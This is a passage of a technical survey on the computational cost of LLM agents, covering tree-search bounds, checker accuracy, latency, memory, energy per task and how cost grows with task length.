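Kearns and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm that relies only on such a simulator. They placed the only reward at a random leaf of a binary tree. Since no partial path indicates where the reward is, any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to choose near-optimal actions.

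This is the extreme case of a task whose partial results can't be judged. An agent that guesses among five options is right with probability 0.2 at each step, so at depth 10 it needs 5¹⁰ attempts on average, or about 9.8 million, as many as there are leaves. A model that is right 80% of the time needs 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3. A better model reduces the number that is raised to the power of the depth, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with depth.

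A search can also merge paths that lead to the same state, which limits the number of nodes to at most the number of reachable states times the depth. Ten independent edits to a program can be made in 3.6 million orders, but they produce only 1,024 different combinations of finished edits. To merge these paths, an agent program would have to compare the files rather than the contexts, which all differ because they record the order of the edits.

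UCT was designed to do better when early results help identify good actions. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) proved that its chance of choosing the wrong first action falls to zero as the number of iterations grows. The proof doesn't show that the chance falls quickly in a deep tree.

In tests on artificial two-player games, the number of iterations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the branching factor and D is the depth. With two moves per turn, going from depth 10 to depth 20 would therefore take 32 times as many iterations, compared with 1,024 times for exhaustive search. The sum of all the move values decided the winner in these games, so even a randomly sampled game gave some information about its early moves.

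Early results can also be misleading. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which the best path looks worse the further the search follows it. In a tree of depth 20, leaving the path at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on, but following it to the end gives 1. UCT spends nearly all its iterations on branches that leave the path early. A coding agent could face the same pattern if a quick patch passed 95% of the tests, while the proper fix broke more tests with each step until the last.

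Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended the result to the selection rule in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. For a variant that explores more than standard UCT, their formula gives a minimum of 2¹⁰²⁴ iterations at depth 32, a number with 309 digits. Exhaustive search at that depth would check only about 4.3 billion leaves. The paper gives the 2¹⁰²⁴ figure for depth 25, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms where the formula requires base-2 ones.

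This worst case is a poor guide to typical performance. Orseau and Munos point out that their bound doesn't apply when results never vary and the program avoids revisiting finished paths. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of iterations.

Coquelin and Munos proposed safer algorithms, but their general guarantees are still exponential in depth. One of the algorithms can discard a branch early if the leaves within it have similar values. Search then takes little computation, because a few samples from a branch are enough to predict the values of its other leaves. An accurate step checker keeps computation low for the same reason.

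### Re-reading, restoring and irreversible actions

A Go program can copy a board position with almost no computation, but an LLM agent has to read a context and restore an environment at each node.

Every call includes the path from the root in its input. With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 more tokens per step, a single agent reads 77,000 tokens over seven steps. A full LATS iteration of the same depth, which proposes and scores five children at each level, reads about 840,000. Doubling the depth to 14 raises this to 2.7 million, because the number of calls doubles and the paths get longer.

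Caching lowers the cost because siblings share the path above them. If the scoring instructions come at the end of the prompt, the program processes each child's text as new input only once. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, the iteration's input would then cost about $1.52, compared with 23 cents for the single agent. Fifty iterations would cost up to $76.

LATS also increases the number of input tokens by storing failed paths and the model's reflections on them, then adding both to the context in later iterations. If each iteration added a failed path of 14,000 tokens and none were removed, every call in the eleventh iteration would begin with 140,000 tokens of failed paths. Total input tokens would then grow with the square of the number of iterations, so a program needs to limit how many failed paths it keeps.

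The agent also has to return to earlier states. When the state is only text, as in a mathematics problem, the program can copy the earlier context. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage of language tasks. But when a coding agent has changed files or a database, restoring the context doesn't undo those changes. The program must either save a copy of the environment at each node or restart and replay the earlier actions.

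Replaying needs no model calls, but the number of tool calls grows with the square of the depth. If an agent tries five options at each of ten levels and replays the path before every option, it carries out 50 new actions and 225 repeated ones. At 20 levels, there are 100 new actions and 950 repeated ones. If each action takes ten seconds, the replays take about 38 minutes at depth 10 and 2.6 hours at depth 20. Replaying also fails if the environment has changed. For example, the same clicks can lead somewhere else if a website has sold its last item.

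Some actions can't be undone. Kearns and colleagues distinguish a simulator, which can return to any state, from "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows one continuous path. LATS assumes that the agent can return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. The agent carries out every option it expands, so comparing five versions of an email would mean sending all five. In their shopping experiment, the agent could try up to 30 paths for each instruction, and a path could end with a purchase, which was harmless only because the shop was simulated.

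An agent can search in a copy of the environment, if one exists, or have a model predict what an action would do, though predictions need extra model calls and can be wrong. The agent can also postpone irreversible actions until the search is over, but then it can't explore anything that depends on their results, such as the reply to an email.

### How accurate a checker has to be

With GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% of 100 HotPotQA questions correctly, but it had good feedback. The environment told the agent whether each final answer was correct, and the model scored the steps in between. Choosing the best of 250 independent attempts by a simple agent gave 42%, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the gain. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scores, LATS fell to 37%. The experiment provides little evidence about deep trees, though, because the agent could answer most questions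 within four steps.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the checker's accuracy directly. A model wrote database queries or short programs, and a simulated checker scored them using the correct answers but reversed some scores at random. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples several complete programs and picks the highest-scoring one. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the checker was at most 80% accurate, and started to do better at about 90%.

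Even a perfect checker of finished programs didn't always help early in the search. Until a correct program turned up, every step scored zero, so the search had nothing to guide it. Chen and colleagues examined 25 cases from one set of queries in which tree search failed but repeated correction succeeded. In 12 of them, the search had picked the wrong step from several with equal scores.

The table shows how accurately real models, used as checkers, chose between a correct and an incorrect program on GSM8K and two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird.

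| Checker | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

Running the database queries improved GPT-3.5's judgement of them by more than 20 points, to about the level at which tree search had helped in the simulation. Yet with this checker, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider questions, while re-ranking solved 67.0%. On Bird, tree search solved 22.7% and re-ranking 22.3%, but tree search took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

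One reason is that a fixed test set can overstate how well a checker will do during a search. The search keeps producing new candidates and favours those with high scores, including those the checker scores too highly. In this experiment, once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search explored little else. These models are old, so the accuracies in the table don't describe current checkers. The 90% threshold comes from short programs and may not apply to longer tasks.

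Later studies found the same problem with process reward models, which are trained to score intermediate steps. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search beat repeated sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search used more computation than picking the best of several complete answers but was no more accurate. The models' scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. The tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished answers.

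In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain mathematically why a larger search can lead to worse choices. The program picks the candidate with the highest score, and the more bad candidates there are, the more likely it is that one gets a very high score by chance. If each bad step has a 5% chance of getting such a score, the chance that at least one does is 19% with four bad steps and 62% with nineteen. Keeping several partial paths reduces the danger, because the search fails only if all of them are wrong. Joo and Klabjan improved guided search by 17–35% on average by keeping paths that scored well and differed from one another.

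The program can also score a step by completing the path several times and counting how often the result is correct. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), such estimates guide search considerably more efficiently than trained process reward models do. But they don't remove the exponential growth. In the 30-step example, even after a correct first step, only one completion in 646 would succeed, so the several completions used to score that step would usually all fail.

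Another approach is to go back further after an error, since it may only become visible some time after the choice that caused it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested this at points where a small language model had made mistakes. The model produced a correct completion 33% of the time when it continued from the same point, 37% when it first went back one token, and 79% when it went back eight. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that backtracking can keep a checker's errors from building up over a long output, under certain assumptions about those errors.

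Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLIDE* that running a separate checker on every candidate step takes a lot of computation. Larger steps need fewer checks and make the tree shallower. In their programming experiments, Zhou and colleagues treated each complete program as a single step and ran tests on it, so eight iterations with five candidates each produced at most 40 programs. The disadvantage is that there is no feedback until a program is complete.

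*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tree search works best where the final result can be checked reliably, as with unit tests or numerical answers. Typical gains in these areas are 10–40% compared with a single attempt in which the model always takes its most likely continuation. A search with 16 to 128 iterations, the range the paper lists for mathematics, uses far more computation than a single attempt, so these gains don't show that tree search beats the same number of independent attempts.

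## Execution time, memory and energy as measured

A tree search makes many more model calls than a single attempt, but it can finish sooner if enough of them run at the same time. Token counts predict time, memory and energy poorly, so researchers have measured all three directly.

### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defines elapsed time as the sum of step times along this path, and cost as the sum over all steps.

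In this invented example, an agent changes how a program calculates tax.

| Step | Starts after | Takes | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the work | – | 20 s | 20 s |
| 2. Read the documentation | 1 | 40 s | 60 s |
| 3. Search the code | 1 | 30 s | 50 s |
| 4. Write the change | 2 and 3 | 60 s | 120 s |
| 5. Write tests | 2 | 50 s | 110 s |
| 6. Run the tests | 4 and 5 | 90 s | 210 s |
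| 7. Report the result | 6 | 10 s | 220 s |

The steps take 300 seconds if run one after another, but 220 if independent steps overlap. The critical path is steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Writing the tests twice as fast would save no time, because step 6 would still have to wait for step 4. Reading the documentation twice as fast would save only 10 seconds, because the code search would then finish last. If a faster model halved the time for every step except running the tests, the total would fall to 155 seconds. None of these changes has to affect the number of tokens.

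*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, measures the gain from parallel work by dividing total model and tool time by elapsed time. Here the gain is 300/220, or 1.36. *MS-Eval* (2026) counts critical steps, which are the lead agent's steps plus, for each group of parallel workers, the steps of the worker that takes the most. If a lead agent takes 5 steps and its three workers take 4, 6 and 20, the count is 25. Adding a fourth worker would lower the count only if it took over some of the 20 steps. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that such counts ignore differences in tool speed, so a ten-minute test run counts the same as opening a file.

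Large groups are also more likely to be delayed by one slow call. If each call has a 95% chance of finishing within 30 seconds, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 86% for three calls, 60% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred. According to *SquidAgent*, parallel systems often miss their expected speed-up and can be slower than sequential ones. Its scheduler runs work in parallel only if the slowest worker's estimated cost, plus the cost of rebuilding context and reconciling results, is lower than the cost of running the work in sequence.

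In Shi and colleagues' measurements on GSM8K, two methods cost about the same, but one took three times as long. A vote over several independent answers cost about 0.19 cents per question and took 10.6 seconds. GDesigner, a system that learns how to organise a team of agents, cost 0.18 cents and took 32.3 seconds. GDesigner was more accurate, at 93.3% against 89.9%.

Shi and colleagues also trained a system to shorten its critical path. It took 11.7 seconds, against 48.1 for an earlier system of the same kind, with similar accuracy. Its cost also fell by three quarters, so the system saved much of that time by doing less work, not only by arranging the work better.

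### Model time and tool time

The broadest early study of these costs is by a group at the Korean university KAIST, separate from the Kim, Gu and colleagues who compared agent teams. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, tested five types of agent:

- chain-of-thought, which reasons in a single call without tools
- ReAct, the basic loop of model and tool calls
- Reflexion, which retries with written reflections
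- LATS, which uses tree search
- LLMCompiler, which plans several tool calls at once and starts running them while it is still planning

The four benchmarks were HotpotQA, the simulated shop WebShop, competition mathematics and HumanEval, though not every agent suited every benchmark. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and Llama 3.1 70B, which ran on eight. The comparisons of accuracy and resource use tested each setting on 50 questions.

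The agents with tools made 9.2 times as many model calls as chain-of-thought on average, and LATS made 71 per request. The model took 69.4% of elapsed time and tools took 30.2%. A WebShop action took as little as 20 milliseconds, while a Wikipedia lookup for HotpotQA took 1.2 seconds. On HotpotQA and the mathematics problems, the GPU was idle up to 54.5% of the time.

An agent can rarely fill these gaps with its own work, because its next model call depends on the tool's result. Even LLMCompiler overlapped model calls and tool calls for only 18.2% of its running time.

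Measurements from 2026 show a much wider range. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with two newer open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on H100 GPUs. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several programs for building agents, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding tasks from the start of the agent's environment setup. *IdleSpec* (2026) included tasks in which agents train machine-learning models.

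| Measurements | Share of time in the model | Share in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Shin and colleagues, average | 69% | 30% |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 71–98% | 2–29% |
| *AgentLens*, several frameworks | 47–78% | 22–43% |
| *AgentCgroup*, coding | 40–45% | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |
| *IdleSpec*, training models | under 8% | over 92% |

No division of execution time between the model and its tools is typical, because it depends on the task, the model's speed and whether the measurement includes start-up. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications, whose runs lasted from seconds to several hours. In five of them, tools and environments took at least as much time as the model. An agent operating a desktop spent over 70% of its time on the desktop software, and a research agent spent 90% running experiments.

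A few slow tool calls account for most of the waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' logs of everyday coding, a request took 4.3 minutes on average. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. Speeding up a typical file read would therefore hardly shorten a request, while avoiding one unnecessary test run could save minutes.

### How tool delay changes the best choice of model

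When tools are slow, an agent can spend a long time on a task while using few tokens. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an agent's budget in elapsed time instead of tokens.

Suppose a small model needs one second per step and a large one needs four. If tool calls are instant, the small model can complete 600 steps in ten minutes and the large one 150. If every tool call takes 50 seconds, both complete 11. The small model loses its speed advantage, so the quality of each step matters more.

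Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on text adventure games, using the same hardware throughout. They added delays of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action. In one game without delays, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models when the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds. With 50-second delays, the largest model did best in all four games. The three smallest models lagged at every delay, so taking more steps helped only a model that was already reasonably capable.

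Ma and colleagues found that models adapted poorly to a time limit. When the limit was three quarters of the time a model normally took on competition mathematics, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each finished a third of the problems in time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to use its time well finished 53%.

Some newer models can closely match a requested running time, though they don't necessarily use that time productively. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to spend 5, 20 or 80 minutes on a computer-aided design task in Codex, and it took 5.2, 20.6 and 80.8 minutes. For the same requests, Claude Fable 5.1 took 13.4, 15.6 and 20.4 minutes in Claude Code, but 51, 67 and 115 minutes in Codex, so running time depends on the agent program as well as the model.

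### Caching and memory

In Kim, Shin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, the model's input began at about 1,000 tokens and grew to three or four times that as results accumulated. Reusing the KV cache between calls cut the agents' prefill time by 60.1% but their total model time by only 15.7%, because most of that time went to generating output.

Caching helped much more when many users shared the GPU than it did for a single request. It raised the number of ReAct requests the server could handle by a factor of 5.62, compared with 1.03 for an ordinary chatbot. Without caching, one agent's long prefill delays the output of every other agent on the same GPU.

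Serving several agents at once also makes use of the time that would otherwise be idle while an agent waits for a tool. ReAct agents run one at a time answered 0.10 HotpotQA questions per second. Running them together raised this to 2.6, about 25 times as many, but each answer took 2.1 times as long. On WebShop, where tools respond almost immediately, throughput rose only 6.2-fold.

Memory is a limiting factor. The agents with tools needed 3.0 times as much KV cache as chain-of-thought on average, and up to 5.4 times. Sharing the cache between branches cut memory use in LATS by 64.8%.

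Yuan and colleagues measured what happens when memory runs out by increasing the number of Qwen agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Maximum agents at once | Input served from cache | Tokens written per second, per request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 |
| 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 |
| 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 |

If all the agents were writing at once, total output would fall from about 450 tokens per second with 15 agents to about 260 with 25. Adding agents beyond the memory limit can therefore reduce total output. With enough memory, decode took 91% to 98.6% of model time. Once the cache overflowed, the server had to reprocess old text, which also slowed the agents that were writing.

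Chang and colleagues found that one Claude Code session with a large DeepSeek model could take up to 11 gigabytes of KV cache. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports that the reusable context of coding agents would take between 3 and 134 gigabytes with GLM-4.7, depending on its length. The commands an agent runs also need ordinary computer memory. Chang and colleagues found a median peak of 0.8 gigabytes per session, but one session reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing code.

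The best place to keep an agent's cache while a tool runs depends on how long the tool takes. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that tools report their progress to the server, so the server doesn't have to predict the delay.

### How much accuracy the extra time buys

In the KAIST study, Reflexion's early retries raised accuracy much more per second than its later ones. On HotpotQA, increasing its average time from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds raised accuracy by four percentage points. Starting from 56.0 seconds, another four-point gain took 269.5 more seconds, 31 times as much extra time. The exact ratio is uncertain, since four points on 50 questions is only two answers.

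The study found a similar pattern when it allowed ReAct more steps. Accuracy and average time levelled off, but the 95th percentile of elapsed time kept rising because a few questions took every step allowed. Up to a point, adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy and also reduced the average time, because the agent needed fewer steps.

Increasing the number of children per node from one to 16 raised LATS's accuracy on HotpotQA by 14.4 percentage points and cut its average time by 196.3 seconds. With 16 children, LATS can explore many paths at once and is likely to find a good one sooner than with one child, when it has no alternatives to compare at each step and must rely on successive attempts.

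This result depends on having enough GPU capacity for the extra calls. The original LATS research code ran its calls one after another, so Kim, Shin and colleagues rewrote it to run them in parallel. Without that change, the larger tree might well have been slower.

### Energy per task

Kim, Shin and colleagues then measured the GPU energy of Reflexion and LATS at their most accurate settings on HotpotQA and compared it with the energy of a single chatbot answer from the same model.

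| Model and method | Accuracy | Time | GPU energy | Compared with a chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chatbot answer | – | 4 s | 0.32 Wh | 1 |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.5 Wh | 131 |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.8 Wh | 72 |
| 70B, chatbot answer | – | 6 s | 2.55 Wh | 1 |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.4 Wh | 137 |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.5 Wh | 62 |

With both models, LATS used roughly half as much energy as Reflexion and was more accurate. It used less energy mostly because it finished sooner. Average power, calculated as energy divided by time, was between 215 and 235 watts per GPU in all four agent runs. With LATS, the larger model used seven times as much energy as the smaller one and was two percentage points more accurate, a difference of one question out of 50.

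Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server, not just its GPUs. The server, which had two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, one at a time. Each task used about 830 watt-hours on average. The server drew 1,406 watts, which implies about 35 minutes per task. The GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was working and 150 while tools ran, but the CPUs stayed active throughout. Across the workloads in the study, measuring only the GPUs would have missed 41% to 45% of the energy.

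The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules that the same server used when it answered 16 chatbot requests per second. Most of that gap comes from batching, in which a GPU generates tokens for several requests together. When the server solved mathematics problems one at a time, without tools, it used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the chatbot figure. That leaves a factor of roughly two for long contexts and tool delays.

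Batching also matters for the KAIST study's projections, which assume that no requests share a GPU. If ChatGPT's users made 71.4 million agent requests a day, each using as much energy as Reflexion with the 70B model, the GPUs would draw about 1 gigawatt. At Google Search's volume of 13.7 billion requests a day, they would draw 199 gigawatts, over 40% of the average load on the US grid.

Kim, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they left out batching, but consider the lower projection conservative. It assumes one request per user per day, leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, and uses a model much smaller than the leading ones. However, it also assumes that every request uses the setting that requires the most energy. In their tests, batching requests from ReAct agents raised throughput as much as 25-fold on the same GPU. If batching cut the energy per request by even a factor of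 ten, the projected 1 gigawatt would fall to 100 megawatts. Agents with long contexts may gain less, because fewer fit in memory at once.

Energy figures for commercial agents are mostly estimates. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published figures for AI energy use and derived a reference value of 150 watt-hours for a task delegated to a coding agent, compared with 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) modelled ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Its central estimate is 248 kilowatt-hours, or about 330 watt-hours for each of the 752 requests. By contrast, *AgentStop* (2026) measured about 3 watt-hours per failed bug fix on a laptop. The model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and it solved only 18.8% of the bugs.

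| Task | Energy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Failed bug fix on a laptop | 3 Wh | Measured |
| Delegated coding task, commercial agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | Estimated from token logs |
| Claude Code request | 330 Wh (140–780) | Modelled from token logs |
| Bug fix on a server without batching | 830 Wh | Measured, whole server |

The largest uncertainty in the two middle rows is the energy needed to read cached text. Bahi's reference value comes from an analysis of one person's usage, which varied this energy between 1% and 25% of the energy needed to read new input. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model, attention to the context accounts for about 90% of the energy, but the formula was calibrated on requests with only 500 input tokens. A different assumption about the energy needed to read memory divides the estimate by 3.2. EcoLogits, which does not count input, estimates only about 10 kilowatt-hours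 for the same ten weeks.

Token logs can also be incomplete. Vartziotis and colleagues found that Claude Code's main log recorded only each subagent's last model call, so it undercounted subagent tokens tenfold. Correcting this raised the estimated total energy by only about 5%, because the engineer delegated little work and most of the subagents' calls used a small model.

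## How closely cost follows the difficulty of the task

Doubling the length of a task can double the compute an agent uses or multiply it by several hundred, depending mostly on how soon the agent finds its mistakes.

### Errors found at once and errors found at the end

The arithmetic from the tree-search example, in which one wrong step ruins the result, also applies to a single agent on a long task. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right. If errors show only at the end, a 100-step task takes about 2.7 attempts on average and a 500-step task about 152. If the agent can redo wrong steps immediately, the total number of steps stays close to the length of the task.

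| Steps in the task | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average steps, errors found at the end | Average steps, errors found at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 200 | 13% | 1,493 | 202 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 76,000 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million | 1,010 |

Modest improvements in accuracy or error detection bring an agent's step count most of the way down from the worst case to the best. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the 500-step task takes about 825 steps even if errors show only at the end. If accuracy stays at 99% but the agent notices nine out of ten errors and repairs each one in five extra steps, the task takes about 860. Token use grows faster than the step count if the agent re-reads its full history.

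### The half-life model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has the best-known data on how success falls with task length. It describes each model by its 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, with horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

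Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work in a task could explain METR's first results. Under this model, the time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If errors show only at the end, an agent with a half-life of one hour needs an average of 2 full attempts for a one-hour task, 16 for a four-hour task and 256 for an eight-hour task.

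The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

A constant failure rate fit the human results less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas the model predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that humans may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may mix people of different ability.

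Ord has since changed position. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports, Ord now thinks that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao also cites an analysis by Hamilton that fits success at task length t to

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The exponent makes a large difference to the cost of long tasks, as in this calculation for a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon.

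| κ | Chance of success | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 0.4% | 256 |
| 0.75 (middle of the range for models) | 3.7% | 27 |
| 0.37 (humans) | 22% | 4.5 |

However, a lower κ makes a model less reliable on short tasks. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, a model would succeed on 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes. With κ at 0.75, it would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about 6 minutes.

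Zhao argues that these curves can't show what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 55% success at one hour would imply only 9% at four hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

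As with self-correction, the average success rate is a poor basis for a budget. The four-hour tasks here need 129 attempts each on average, because the harder ones need 256, but a budget based on the 25% average success rate would allow only four.

Repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ in this way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the half-life model implies, because an agent that fails once will often fail every time.

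The chance of getting a step right can also depend on how long the task is. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a set number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared at the start. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The largest cause appeared to be the longer lists that the model had to work from. An agent that is 99% accurate per step on a 100-step task may therefore be less accurate per step on a 500-step task, which would raise the cost above the figures in the first table.

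Errors in the human times also affect any forecast for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its times come from skilled professionals with little knowledge of the project, so someone familiar with the code might need much less time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they double. Under the half-life model, a task four half-lives long needs 16 attempts. If the true half-life were 2.3 times longer, the task would need about 3 attempts, and if it were 2.3 times shorter, about 590.

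### A million steps without an error

At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, and with 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 dependent moves.

MAKER gives each move to a separate model call with a small, focused task and has no outside checker. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), the program repeats the call for the same move until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of the others.

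To estimate the number of votes needed, suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree. The chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is then about (1/99)^k. With a required lead of four, this is about 1 in 96 million per step, so a million-step task has a 1% chance of any error. Each step takes 4.1 votes on average, and the million-step task takes about 4.3 million calls. A 500-step task would need a lead of only three and about 1,530 calls, which is three times as many as with a perfect step checker but a fiftieth as many as without one.

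Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Total computation therefore grows slightly faster than the number of steps. Each call covers one move, so the agents also don't have to process a growing history.

Few tasks suit this method of dividing up work and voting on the answers. The Towers of Hanoi does because it has a known procedure with one correct move at each point, so the work can be divided in advance and the votes compared exactly. Exact comparison is harder when the task is to write software, since two correct programs may share hardly any lines. Voting also fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because adding votes then makes that answer more likely to win.

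### What coding agents spend on harder bugs

Most agents work between these extremes, running tests and repairing some of their errors. Bai and colleagues recorded the computational cost of this in the most detail. They had eight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the same agent program, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2.

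Tasks that experts considered harder used more tokens on average, but the groups overlapped considerably. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 somewhat understates the relationship. The experts' ratings formed only three groups, and with so many ties the usual version of tau stays below 1 even when agreement is perfect.

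Token use also varied when the same model repeated the same task. Across four attempts, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest. The paper's abstract mentions differences of up to 30-fold, but those are extremes. Re-reading amplifies differences in the number of steps. If tokens grow with the square of the number of steps, an attempt with 1.4 times as many steps uses twice the tokens, and one with 5.5 times as many uses 30 times.

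The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Among the less efficient models, about half of all file actions were repeats.

A larger budget may still help. Attempts often use many tokens because they are going badly, so measuring the effect of a budget requires changing the limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Performance improved substantially on several benchmarks, including difficult mathematics and command-line tasks. In one of their two conditions, though, the agent received feedback on whether each answer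 was correct, which real users usually can't provide.

Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. Every model used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve.

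The choice of model affected token use as much as the task did. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the ranking of models by token use was similar on the tasks that all of them solved. Despite its high token use, Kimi-K2 was the least accurate of the eight models.

Bai and colleagues divided each attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 into five phases: setting up, exploring the code, fixing the bug, validating the fix and closing out. Exploring and fixing took 64% of the steps. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, but they rose smoothly. Cost jumped suddenly when a step added new material, such as by opening a file, running tests or writing a script.

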